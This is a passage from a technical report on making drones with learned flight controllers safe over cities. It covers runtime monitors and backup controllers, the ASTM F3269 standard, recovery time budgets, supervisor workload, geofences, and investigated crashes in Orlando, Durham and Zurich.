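The case for learned controllers is weaker for rotor failures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, report 95 per cent success with weakened motors, against 86 per cent for earlier adaptation methods, but only in simulation. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that little work on learned control covers stabilisation after a propeller fails. In the most demanding real flights, reported in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors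 Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), a drone with a failed rotor flew through cluttered rooms and forests. Its controller was not learned; it detects the failure and computes its commands from the equations of flight. A city could therefore require drones to survive a lost rotor without requiring a neural network.

### From the test hall to the street

The table compares the conditions of the main flights with learned components.

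| Flights | Drone | Source of position | Hardest condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferede and colleagues | Two small racing drones | Motion capture | Racing indoors, no added wind | Without varied training, the drones missed the gates |
| Bahnam and colleagues | Racing drone, 5-inch propellers | Own camera | Up to 100 km/h indoors | 38 of 43 succeeded with the most reliable network |
| Habel and colleagues | 50 g | Motion capture | Fan wind of 3.5 m/s | 39 of 40 completed with INDI, 15 of 40 with PID |
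| Hermeler and colleagues | 371 g, soft frame | Motion capture | Wall impact at 5 m/s | 19 of 22 recovered, 1 of 14 with standard autopilot |
| Eschmann and colleagues, outdoors | Up to 2.4 kg | Onboard sensors | Gusts of 10 m/s | No instability seen, no failure count |

Three of the five used motion capture, in which cameras around a room track markers on the drone, to measure its position. This avoids the satellite positioning errors that tall buildings cause, so those results apply to a controller with a nearly perfect state estimate. Bahnam and colleagues did not use motion capture, and errors in the state estimate caused some of their crashes.

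Wind at these speeds affects a light drone more than a heavy one. With the drag area that Habel and colleagues used in simulation, a 3.5 m/s wind pushes their 50-gram drone with a force equal to about 18 per cent of its weight. For a 25 kg drone with a drag area of 0.5 m², the wind would have to reach about 12 m/s to have the same effect. But the heavier drone's larger propellers take longer to change speed, and Habel and colleagues say that larger drones would need new tuning and new tests.

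The 40 flights with INDI were also short. Habel and colleagues list 9 to 14 seconds per course, for a total of less than eight minutes in the air.

A drone also needs room to recover. Hermeler and colleagues' drone hit the wall at a height of 1.5 metres and sank to within 0.3 metres of the floor in its lowest recovery. It drifted through a space about 2 metres long and 1.4 metres wide. People on a street 30 metres below would not notice these movements, but if a drone were hovering 4 metres above a pavement, a drop of 1.2 metres would bring it to within about a metre of a standing adult's head.

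## Monitors, backup controllers and remote supervisors

A learned flight controller keeps sending motor commands even in conditions it wasn't trained for, so something else on board has to detect the problem. The usual solution is runtime assurance. A runtime monitor, software that checks in flight whether a component can still be trusted, watches the learned controller, and a backup controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. The backup may fly more slowly or less accurately, but engineers can analyse it in advance. *ASTM F3269*, a guide by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues to the industry standard on the method, traces the idea to control engineering of the late 1990s and to the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

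### When to switch

Many times a second, the software goes through the same steps:

1. The learned component proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the drone's state after that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still bring the drone to safety from there.
4. If it could, the drone carries out the command. If not, the backup takes over.

Let B be the set of states from which the backup can keep the drone safe, and let f(x, u) be the state the drone reaches from state x after command u. The monitor accepts u only if f(x, u) lies in B. A drone that starts in B then never leaves it, whatever command the learned component outputs.

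Step 3 is easy to get wrong because a drone that hasn't hit anything may already be unable to avoid a crash. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 m/s and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². Braking takes 10 metres, and if the monitor and switch need 0.3 seconds, the drone covers another 3 metres first. The switch therefore has to start at least 13 metres from the wall. If it starts only 5 metres away, the drone has 2 metres left for braking and hits the wall at almost 9 m/s.

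### What the ASTM standard requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies this approach to drones. It covers any "complex function", such as a machine-learning component or off-the-shelf part, that has not gone through aviation's usual development checks. The designer surrounds that function with an input manager that checks incoming data, a monitor, a switch and one or more backups, which the standard calls recovery functions.

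The designer also sets two limits. The outer one marks the states that the aircraft must never reach, and the inner one triggers the switch to the backup. The gap between them gives the backup room to keep the aircraft from crossing the outer limit.

The standard defines coverage as the overlap between the situations in which a monitor works and those in which a recovery function works. Suppose an operator wants to fly a learned controller in winds up to 15 m/s, but the monitor is reliable only up to 12 m/s and the backup can control the drone only up to 10 m/s. Coverage then ends at 10 m/s, and the designer must ensure that the drone does not fly in stronger wind, however well the learned controller handles it.

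Runtime assurance still takes considerable engineering effort. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor and backup need the same level of assurance that the function they guard would have needed on its own. That effort goes into a smaller body of readable code instead of a large network. The manufacturer can later change the learned component with little change to the approval, provided the update does not alter the monitor's sensors or settings. This is an advantage for software that improves with data.

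### Control barrier functions

Checking every possible future on a small computer takes too long, so many monitors reduce the question to one number. Engineers define a safety margin h(x) that is positive when the state x is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. A control barrier function is such a margin combined with a limit on how fast it may shrink. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, use a version for software that works in steps:

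h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(present state)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.2, a command may use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin in one step. A margin of 10 metres may shrink to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, but never to zero. When a learned command breaks the rule, the software replaces it with the closest command that obeys it. The learned component therefore still controls the drone most of the time.

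The rule protects the drone only if some available command can satisfy it. Suppose h is simply the distance to a wall, the software takes ten steps a second, and a drone with 5 metres of margin flies at 10 m/s. It uses up 1 metre in the next step, which the rule allows. The step after that may use only 0.8 metres, so the drone would have to slow to 8 m/s within a tenth of a second. That takes 20 m/s² of braking, four times what the drone in the façade example can do. The remedy is to subtract the braking distance:

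h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the wall, v is the drone's speed towards it, and a is the braking the drone can achieve. Full braking leaves this margin unchanged, so the drone always has a command that obeys the rule. Gusts and a heavy parcel reduce a, so an engineer who enters the value for an empty drone in still air will overestimate the margin. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the same method on a research F-16 jet.

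### The time budget

A drone whose motors stop at 60 metres reaches the ground after √(2 × 60/9.81), or 3.5 seconds, if we ignore drag. The backup has less time than that because it also has to stop the fall. If thrust returns after t seconds and the motors can lift R times the drone's weight, the drone loses a total height of

H = ½ · g · t² · R/(R − 1)

The table gives the latest moment at which full thrust can return for a lightly loaded drone (R = 2) and a heavily loaded one (R = 1.25).

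| Height | Unpowered fall to the ground | Latest return of thrust, R = 2 | Latest return of thrust, R = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 3.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 30 m | 2.5 s | 1.7 s | 1.1 s |
| 10 m | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 4 m | 0.9 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |

These figures are for a drone that stops exactly at ground level, so it would hit anyone standing beneath it. To stop 2 metres above the pavement after a failure at 4 metres, the lightly loaded drone needs thrust within 0.45 seconds.

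ASTM requires designers to count every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including detection, choice of backup and switching. For example, a monitor that runs ten times a second and waits for three alarms in a row might take up to 0.3 seconds to detect a failure. Switching might then take 0.05 seconds, speeding up the motors 0.2 and turning the drone upright 0.5. The total of 1.05 seconds is short enough at 60 metres with either load, barely short enough at 30 metres for the loaded drone, and too long at 10 metres with either load. Early signs of failing control, such as the rotor-speed pattern described above, can add about half a second of warning, but only when the failure builds up gradually.

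Height therefore gives more time to recover from a failure, but delivery drones are lowest when they are closest to people. A drone falling from 4 metres hits the ground more slowly than one falling from 60, but a 36 kg drone still lands with about 1,400 joules, five times the energy of the hardest blow in the ASSURE cadaver tests. At that height, a monitor can't be relied on to recover the drone after a failure, so it has to prevent the failure or keep people out from underneath.

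### Switching when the surroundings look unfamiliar

The most direct warning for a learned component would be a measure of how much the current situation differs from its training conditions. *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor based on this idea. One network compresses a map of the drone's immediate surroundings into 128 numbers. A second network has learned how these numbers are distributed in the training environment, and it estimates how probable the new ones are. If they are too improbable, the software switches from a learned controller to a conventional one that computes a collision-free path and follows it.

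They tested this in simulation, in two simple spaces and two built from scans of an underground course used in a DARPA robotics contest. They trained the learned controller and the monitor in one simple space and one underground space, then flew between 100 pairs of start and goal points in each of the four spaces. The table shows the share of flights that reached the goal, followed by the average time taken.

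| Simulated space | Learned controller | Conventional controller | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a block (familiar) | 100%, 36 s | 100%, 40 s | 99%, 39 s |
| Room with pillars (unfamiliar) | 71%, 28 s | 94%, 60 s | 92%, 51 s |
| Tunnels (familiar) | 88%, 43 s | 93%, 145 s | 92%, 46 s |
| Large chamber (unfamiliar) | 76%, 38 s | 86%, 133 s | 84%, 51 s |

The monitor clearly helped among the pillars, where it prevented most of the learned controller's failures. The gain in the chamber, 84 successes against 76, is small enough to be chance. The most reliable benefit of switching was speed, since the combined system crossed the chamber in well under half the time the conventional controller took.

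The conventional controller alone did one or two points better than the combination in all four spaces, which is the more telling comparison for a bystander. Each gap is too small to mean much by itself. Ward and colleagues suggest that the monitor misjudges some situations and that the conventional controller fails more often when it takes over in mid-flight. The second cause would breach the switching condition, because their monitor measures unfamiliarity and does not check whether the backup can still recover. In a cave, for example, the drone may already be flying too fast toward a wall when the monitor detects that the surroundings are unfamiliar.

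A city adds further difficulties. The simulator had no wind, and a monitor that looks only at the shape of the surroundings would not detect a chipped propeller. A familiar street with a new cable across it may look almost exactly like the training data. The alarm threshold is also hard to set, because most new streets are unfamiliar but not dangerous. A monitor that flags the strangest 1 per cent of ordinary scenes and runs ten times a second raises an alarm about every ten seconds of normal flight.

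### Keeping a safe manoeuvre in reserve

A drone can reject any plan that does not end in a manoeuvre proven safe, rather than judge whether the situation looks normal. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) applies this to drones that follow a leader in formation. At every planning step, a follower drafts a path that begins with its preferred flight and switches at a set time to a manoeuvre that rejoins the leader's path, which the software computed and checked before take-off. It tests the whole draft against the obstacles and the paths that the other drones have committed to. The follower adopts the draft if it passes. If no draft passes, it continues on its previous path, which already ends in a safe manoeuvre.

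The proof resembles the one for the switching rule above. The drones start with safe paths and exchange them only for other safe paths, so they stay safe. The proof holds whatever the source of the desired flight, so the method is attractive for a learned planner, though the study did not include one.

The simulation put a leader and two followers in a space 100 metres on each side with 25 randomly placed cylinders. The drones moved like small aeroplanes, which cannot stop or turn sharply. In 100 trials, the method had no collisions. A controller based on control barrier functions avoided collisions in 22 trials, and one that repeatedly optimises the next stretch of flight avoided them in 68. The optimising controller kept formation better, with an average error of 4.3 against 6.3, because it broke away less often.

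One hundred trials without a collision would not, on their own, rule out a true collision rate of about 3 per cent. The proof is stronger evidence, but it rests on assumptions that don't hold in a city. Vielmetti and colleagues assume a complete map of fixed obstacles, instant and perfect radio contact, and negligible planning time. They also flew three small quadcopters through a narrow gate five times without a collision, but a computer had worked out the paths beforehand and a motion-capture system measured the drones' positions. The experiment shows that real drones can follow such paths but doesn't test whether they can find them in flight.

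The weakest of these assumptions is that the map is up to date. The crane at Tolleson blocked a route that had been clear a few hours earlier, and a reserve manoeuvre along that route would have led into it. A drone therefore needs to keep checking its reserve path with its own sensors and replace it as soon as something new appears there.

### Correcting what a learned policy sees

Zongo and Wei studied a different task, keeping delivery drones apart in shared airspace. Each drone receives the others' broadcast positions and speeds, and once a second a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses whether to slow down, hold speed or speed up. The training used accurate positions, but between tall buildings, errors in satellite positioning can make a drone on a collision course appear to be at a safe distance.

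The simulation had about 65 drones per run, modelled on Amazon's MK30, flying crossing and merging routes about 10 km long. A near-collision meant that two drones came within 100 metres of each other. The simulated positioning errors shifted each drone's reported state in the direction that would best hide the danger, by up to 60 metres in each coordinate and 2 m/s in speed. This is harsher than the effect of ordinary signal reflections, which do not consistently push the error in the worst direction.

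One study compared two safeguards that both start by calculating the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. The first applies a control barrier function to that worst case and, if the policy's chosen action breaks the function's rule, substitutes the closest action that obeys it. The second gives the worst case to the policy as if it were the true situation and lets the policy choose. With a typical setting, the positions given to the policy put two drones up to 84 metres closer together in each coordinate than their reported positions.

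Correcting observations cut near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, averaged over the levels of degradation. Overriding actions made no measurable difference. When the rule gave the most weight to closing speed, the override did worse than no safeguard.

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method looks. The barrier rule looks one second ahead. The policy has learned sequences of small speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and an override partway through disrupts the sequence. The arithmetic supports this explanation. One choice changes a drone's speed by about 2.6 m/s, so opening a 50-metre gap takes about 20 seconds, and a safeguard that reacts only in the last second can barely change the gap. The policy could slow the drone early enough, provided it detected the danger.

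This result is narrow because the barrier rule was hand-written, the engineers added it after training, and it could choose from only three coarse options. An override could do much more on a drone that can brake hard in front of a wall. Correction also raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run when positioning was perfect, presumably because the policy reacted to dangers that were not there. Those rates are based on 2 and 8 events, each in 100 runs, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine if the true rates were equal.

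A regulator would find it hard to choose between the barrier rule and corrected observations. The barrier rule has a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on the policy, while corrected observations have none, because avoiding a collision still depends on what the policy learned. But the guarantee covers only what the rule models, and this rule predicted each step as if the other drone would hold its speed. The correction needs a realistic upper limit on the positioning error and a correct compass heading. All the results come from simulation and concern distances between drones, so they do not translate directly into fewer injuries on the ground.

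### Faulty sensors, false alarms and nowhere to land

A monitor cannot catch an error that it shares with the system it checks. At Pendleton, the software concluded from a wrong height reading that the drone had landed, and a monitor that used the same reading would have made the same mistake. Suppose 30 per cent of a drone's dangerous errors come from a sensor that the monitor also uses, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of the rest. It then catches about 69 per cent of all dangerous errors, which cuts failures by a factor of about three. With no shared sensor, the factor would be about a hundred.

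ASTM therefore requires consistency checks on all the data that reach the monitor and the backup, and allows several monitors with different inputs. An accelerometer provides a simple check for a false landing, because it reads 9.81 m/s² in a drone standing on the ground and close to zero in one that has just begun to fall freely. A monitor could detect that difference within a tenth of a second without measuring height, though this would help only if the motors could restart in time.

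A backup controller can share the learned controller's fault. In the wall collisions described earlier, the standard autopilot, the obvious backup for a learned controller, usually failed because it relied on a wrong velocity estimate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for automatic ground-collision avoidance in crewed aircraft, including that the system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. That is sensible when a pilot is still flying, but on a drone it could leave the failing component in control. The designer therefore needs another backup that works without the lost sensor, even if it only levels the drone and descends.

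False alarms are the price of sensitivity. If the learned component fails λ times an hour, the monitor catches a share c of the failures in time and the backup then succeeds with probability s, the rate of loss of control is

λ · (1 − c · s) + f · q

where f is the number of false alarms an hour and q is the chance that a needless switch ends in a loss of control. Take one failure in 1,000 hours, c = 0.95, s = 0.98, one false alarm every 50 hours and q = 1 in 200. The drone then loses control about once in 5,900 hours, a sixfold improvement, and false alarms cause three in five of the remaining losses. A more sensitive monitor that catches 99 per cent of failures but triples the false alarms would make matters worse, with one loss of control in about 3,000 hours.

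The formula leaves out alarms that end in a controlled landing in the wrong place. If the only backup is to land at once, every false alarm over a festival sends a working drone down into the crowd. Software that looks for an empty landing spot is also least reliable over crowds, as described earlier. A better design has several backups and uses the mildest one that will work. The drone might first slow down, then hover, then fly back the way it came, and land only when it cannot do any of these. ASTM asks for this kind of priority order and suggests choosing the recovery with the lowest risk. It also advises designers to prevent rapid switching between the learned component and the backups, for instance by returning control to the learned component only after several seconds without an alarm. It leaves the acceptable rate of false alarms to the designer.

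Sometimes a backup controller has no safe place within reach. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, and a winged drone that cannot hover has to keep moving. If the drone can fly for another 60 seconds at 10 m/s, it can cover 600 metres, so it cannot reach a clear roof 900 metres away. The route has to be checked for this before the flight. By the standard's logic, a stretch without a reachable safe place lies outside the coverage, and the drone should not fly there. Some designs end the flight on purpose instead. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example from the German Aerospace Center in which a cargo aircraft terminates its flight if it crosses the edge of its permitted area, so that it does not reach a populated one. This works at the edge of a field, but a drone over a city centre may come down somewhere as crowded as the place it was heading for.

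### One person and many drones

A remote supervisor is the last check in many drone operations. US rules allow one person to control only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), but delivery is cheap only if one person can watch many at once.

Researchers estimate how many drones one person can supervise with a measure called fan-out, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone is active divided by the time a person must spend on it. A drone that flies for ten minutes and needs 30 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of 20. That is an upper limit, because a supervisor with 20 such drones would be busy all the time. With ten drones, the supervisor is busy half the time. If calls come at random, about half of them come while the supervisor is busy, and the average wait is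 about 15 seconds.

A remote supervisor watching a dozen drones cannot react in time to save one that is falling. Even an idle supervisor has to notice the alarm, find the right drone on the screen, work out what is wrong and choose a response, and a weak radio link may delay the picture. If this takes 5 seconds, a drone that lost power at 60 metres has been on the ground for a second and a half. The standard permits a human to act as the backup, and test pilots who watch a single experimental drone do this routinely. But a designer should count on one person supervising a dozen drones from several kilometres away only for problems that leave at least a minute to respond.

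Human-factors studies suggest that supervisors run out of attention before they reach the number of drones that the arithmetic allows. In field studies that *GURU* cites, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports comments from experienced drone pilots and other experts who watched several drones at once. One said "I only had time to read the event details for the purple drone". Such comments are weak evidence of how often people miss something, but they show how people can miss details when several events appear together on a shared alarm screen, as they would after a faulty update or a sudden storm.

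Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) measured misses directly in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more, and improved after equally large drops. After small reductions, people still rated their workload as high, as if they were carrying over the effort from the larger group.

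Hunt and colleagues point out that a real control room would detect a vanished drone automatically, so the clips measure attention rather than supervision. The finding is still useful for planning handovers. When a supervisor takes over a colleague's drones, often because something has gone wrong, the number on the screen jumps. Handing them over a few at a time would avoid that jump.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* that adding touch signals to a visual display improved people's awareness of hazards without adding to their workload. They measured both with questionnaires, so the study does not establish that people also acted faster or more correctly.

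Oregon State University and Wing argue in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) that the number of drones per person is probably not what limits performance in a system like Wing's, because its drones respond to unexpected events without human help. They ran the study in Wing's own simulator and designed it around the number of drones, the number of launch sites and unexpected events. The argument is reasonable for events the drones can handle, though Wing has an obvious interest in it. It doesn't settle what happens when the software can't handle an event and a person who has had nothing to do for hours must suddenly understand the situation. Hunt and colleagues note that too little work may also harm vigilance.

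What can be left to a supervisor therefore depends mainly on how much time the decision allows.

| Event | Time available | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Motors stop at 60 m | 1.6 to 2.5 seconds | Software on board |
| Position drifts towards a wall 10 m away at 0.4 m/s | 25 seconds | Software on board, with an alert to the supervisor |
| A crowd gathers on a planned route | Minutes | Supervisor, with automatic rerouting as the default |
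| A drone disappears while others wait to launch | Minutes | Software holds all launches, and a supervisor decides when to resume |
| Several drones report odd heights after an update | Minutes to hours | Supervisor grounds the fleet |

A person adds most during the launch hold. The seven minutes before the second take-off at Tolleson were long enough to find out why a drone had stopped transmitting, or at least to establish that the cause was unknown. Software can impose the hold in a second, but a person should decide when to lift it, because that takes judgement about causes the software was not built to recognise. That person should have the authority to keep the fleet on the ground while orders pile up.

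## Limiting harm once control is lost

Holding further launches does not protect people from a drone that is already out of control. The table lists the measures that can still help, in the order they take effect. Each lowers a term of the expected-deaths formula: the density of people where the drone comes down (σ), the critical area (A) or the chance that a struck person dies (P).

| Measure | What triggers it | What must still work | What it lowers |
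|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced volume | Position beyond a boundary | Position estimate, and a way to turn back or cut power | σ |
| Choice of landing place | Damage, low battery, lost radio link | Thrust, steering, and a camera or map | σ |
| Flight termination | Fence breach or failed self-check | A switch that cuts power | σ, but it can add falls |
| Parachute | Termination or a detected fall | Enough height and an intact line | P |
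| Siren | Termination | Power, and time for people to move | People struck (σ · A) |
| Light or soft airframe | The impact itself | Nothing | P |

### Fenced volumes

Containment keeps a failing drone inside a defined volume of air. The usual method is a geofence, a boundary stored in the software. The software checks the drone's estimated position against this boundary many times a second. In many designs, the drone turns back or hovers at an inner boundary and cuts its motors at an outer one.

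A drone whose motors stop keeps moving forward while it falls. From height H and speed v, it travels up to

d = v · √(2H/g)

before it lands, if we ignore air resistance and wind. At 15 m/s and a height of 30 metres, that is 37 metres, so the outer fence must lie at least that far inside the area that the operator keeps clear of people.

Containment helps most when a drone flies near a crowd. Suppose a route runs over streets with 0.001 people per square metre, and one in ten losses of control becomes a flyaway that reaches a busy area with 0.1 people per square metre. The average density where the drone comes down is then 0.011 people per square metre, almost all of it due to the flyaways. A fence that stops 95% of flyaways cuts that average, and the expected deaths, to about a seventh.

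A fence fails when the position estimate is wrong. On 29 March 2025, one of 540 light-show drones over Durham in England climbed to 196 metres, outside its fence, where its motors cut automatically. It landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the cleared zone, which extended 60 metres from the show. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), vibrations, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's satellite position and height. A drone of this type takes about 13 seconds to fall from 196 metres, and a 5 m/s wind can carry it roughly 60 metres in that time. The cleared zone would have been barely wide enough even for a drone that lost power directly above the edge of the show, falling from that height in that wind.

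A geofence with its own satellite receiver and power switch keeps working when the flight controller has a fault. It fails if tall buildings reflect the satellite signals, because its receiver gets the same reflections as the flight controller's. Only a physical barrier, such as a net or tether, works without measuring position, and neither is practical for a delivery route.

### The Orlando light show

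The same type of drone seriously injured a child in Florida three months before the Durham incident. On 21 December 2024, at about 6.30 p.m., the company Sky Elements launched a holiday show with 500 drones from a small peninsula in Lake Eola, Orlando. Each weighed 2.18 pounds (1 kg) and followed a preprogrammed path. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones failed to accept their launch data, so the crew checked the wireless network and rebooted the fleet minutes before the show. The crew then removed two drones that still showed faults. The rest took off in uneven layers because nobody had sent them the launch file with their final flight paths. They collided as they moved to their first formation, and many fell. One sped towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest.

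ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* reported that, according to the boy's mother, a blade cut his mouth and the drone left an imprint on his chest. He needed open-heart surgery.

The NTSB's final report of September 2026 gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to centre the show over the drones' actual launch site, according to *NTSB* (2026), an account by the local broadcaster WDBO. The centre was about 5 metres off, and the heading the pilot entered was about 7 degrees off. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by 12 metres, so the two errors together roughly account for the show's 18-metre shift towards the spectators.

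The hard fence shifted with the show, and according to the NTSB's preliminary report, the rotation brought it too close to the audience. When an operator draws the fence relative to the centre of the show, any error in that centre also shifts the fence. A fence drawn from the surveyed position of the spectators' barrier would have stayed in place.

The fence also had the wrong margin because the pilot's laptop still used a 5-metre buffer, which Sky Elements had reduced to a standard 1 metre twelve days earlier. The larger buffer let drones stray further before the fence acted. This error probably mattered less than the 18-metre shift. Flight data in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) put the drone that hit the boy at up to 66 mph (29.5 m/s) before it crossed the fence, and at that speed it would cover the extra 4 metres in about a seventh of a second.

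The drone had climbed to about 138 feet (42 metres) and hovered briefly before coming down. A fall from that height, even without air resistance, would reach only 64 mph. If the log is right, the motors or the collision must have added speed, so cutting the power earlier might have reduced the force of the impact. At its last recorded speed, about 45 mph (20 m/s), the drone had 200 joules of kinetic energy, 13 times the lower US limit. The cadaver tests described earlier included impacts at this energy, but those were to the head, so they are of little use for predicting injury to a child's chest.

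After losing control of 43 drones, the pilot let the others finish the show because he judged that pausing it and recovering the drones in mid-air would be more dangerous for the audience. The remaining drones landed without incident. The pilot, who had worked on about 300 shows, later told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented the failure. WDBO reports that the company, Sky Elements, had no formal process for a second person to check the settings. Sky Elements agreed with the findings and now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at the show.

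Neither the preliminary report nor the press accounts of the final one mention learned control. The accident is still relevant to learned components, because if an operator sets up a fence wrongly, it will not contain a drone, regardless of what sent the drone off course.

### Finding empty ground with a camera

A drone that can still steer may be able to avoid people altogether. This applies to a drone with a lost radio link, a fading battery or a failed rotor that it can compensate for. One way to choose the landing place is to plan it before the flight, from a list of roofs, car parks and riverbanks that someone has inspected. Another is to let a learned component find a place in the camera image, usually in four steps:

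1. A neural network assigns each pixel a probability for each class, such as grass, road, roof, water, vehicle or person.
2. The software uses the drone's height and tilt to project the pixels onto the ground, which produces a map.
3. It marks unsafe cells, adds steep or uneven ground from stereo or laser measurements, and widens each hazard by a safety margin.
4. It computes the distance from every remaining cell to the nearest hazard and picks a cell that is both far from hazards and within reach.

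The margin around the landing spot has to cover the drone's width, its position error and the movement of people. A descent from 60 metres at 4 m/s takes 15 seconds, in which a pedestrian can walk about 20 metres. But at a density of 0.01 people per square metre, a circle with a 20-metre radius contains a dozen people on average and is almost never empty. The drone therefore has to use a smaller circle, keep checking it during the descent, and stop or move aside if someone walks in.

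People are harder to detect from higher up. At 60 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view and 1,280 pixels across covers 120 metres of ground at about 9 centimetres per pixel, so a person's head and shoulders are about five pixels wide. If the image is shrunk to 224 pixels across for the network, they are about one pixel wide. Flying lower makes people easier to detect but leaves the drone fewer places to come down.

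Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of this software. Suppose that image, which is 720 pixels high, shows 100 people who each cover about 25 pixels. Together they make up less than 0.3 per cent of it, so a network that labelled them all as pavement could still classify 99.7 per cent of the pixels correctly. Networks also typically recognise roads and buildings much better than people in aerial images. The useful measure is the share of chosen landing spots that contain a person, reported separately for streets, parks and crowds.

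Amazon's and Wing's descriptions of their perception systems give no such figure. Neither Cai and colleagues' simulated landings nor the MK30's collision with a cart at Pendleton, both described earlier, provides one for real landings among people.

The worst error the network can make is to label people as free ground, because the drone then descends on them under full control. Labelling an empty lawn as occupied only sends the drone to another spot, which uses some seconds of battery. The software also looks for the largest empty patch, so if the network labels a dense crowd as gravel, the software may choose it over everywhere else in the image. A drone that steers into a mislabelled crowd hits someone almost every time, whereas one that falls at random over a fairly busy street usually misses everyone.

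How certain the software must be that a landing spot is empty depends on the alternatives. If the drone has to come down within seconds, a spot with a 3 per cent chance of a hidden person is better than one directly below with a 10 per cent chance. If the drone can still reach its base, 3 per cent is far too high. Engineers can make the software more cautious by having it treat every uncertain pixel as occupied, but over a busy street this may leave the drone with nowhere to land.

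### The Philadelphia study

A map can also influence how a damaged drone flies. *PRREACH* (Fronda, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) adjusted a drone's controller so that after a fault the drone would tend to drift away from densely populated blocks of Philadelphia. The method has no learned component and needs no camera.

It starts with a conventional controller, which multiplies the drone's state by a table of gains K to get its thrust and torques. For each kind of fault, the software has a simple linear model of how the drone then responds. From this it computes the reach set for each time step, meaning all the states the drone could be in, given its possible starting points and disturbances. It lays a map of population or buildings over each reach set and takes the average value as the risk p for that step. The total over T steps is

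risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

An optimiser then looks for new gains K′ that are as close as possible to K but keep the risk below a limit. Fronda and colleagues set this limit to the risk that the same flight would pose without a fault.

The simulations gave a 1.5 kg quadrotor a weak rotor, a position-sensor error or a wind disturbance, starting at a random moment in each of 100 flights. The table shows how much lower the average risk of hitting a person was than with the conventional controller. The software computed new controller gains either before take-off or in flight, after the fault had begun.

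| Fault | Gains computed before flight | Gains computed in flight | Average time to compute in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rotor | 24% | 48% | 9 s |
| Sensor error | 8% | 44% | 8 s |
| Wind | 24% | 53% | 54 s |

The version that gives the larger reductions is too slow for a falling drone to use. On a desktop-class processor, the computation took at least 8 seconds on average and almost 400 in the slowest case. Fronda and colleagues therefore suggest using the precomputed gains when time is short. With these, the drone with the weak rotor ended on average about four times as far from its target as with the conventional controller. That loss of accuracy is acceptable in an emergency, provided the software has correctly identified the fault.

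A reduction of a quarter would lower the 3 deaths per million flight hours in the worked example to about 2.3, still more than twice the target. Even that is optimistic. The population map comes from census blocks, which miss temporary crowds. The simulated flights had 25 steps, which at the stated hundredth of a second per step would last only a quarter of a second. The risk values, which fell from 0.79 to 0.61 in one example with a weak rotor, make sense only as relative scores, since a drone over ordinary streets would not hit someone four times in five. The study offers a way to use a map when control is partly lost, but it has not yet shown the benefit on a real drone.

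### The Zurich crash

When a drone can no longer steer, the remaining option is flight termination, which stops the motors and usually deploys a parachute to slow the fall. This limits how far a failing drone can travel, but it also brings down drones that might have recovered. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* describes the most thoroughly documented failure of such a system.

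On 9 May 2019, a four-rotor Matternet M2 flying for Swiss Post in Zurich was returning to the University Hospital after delivering blood samples to a university site. It carried no load and weighed 11.2 kg. About 50 seconds after takeoff, its motion sensors began to record strong vibrations, and the drone pitched back and forth beyond its 20-degree limit.

The flight controller had three motion sensors, but its software, based on a 2017 version of ArduCopter, could run only two state estimates at once. Matternet had configured it to use sensors 1 and 3. Sensor 3 now disagreed with the other two. The software could detect that its two estimates disagreed but could not tell which was wrong, whereas a third estimate could have let it identify sensor 3 as the outlier. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board could not determine why the vibrations began, but considers a bird strike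 or earlier propeller damage the most likely cause. Its report describes conventional filters and thresholds, with no learned component.

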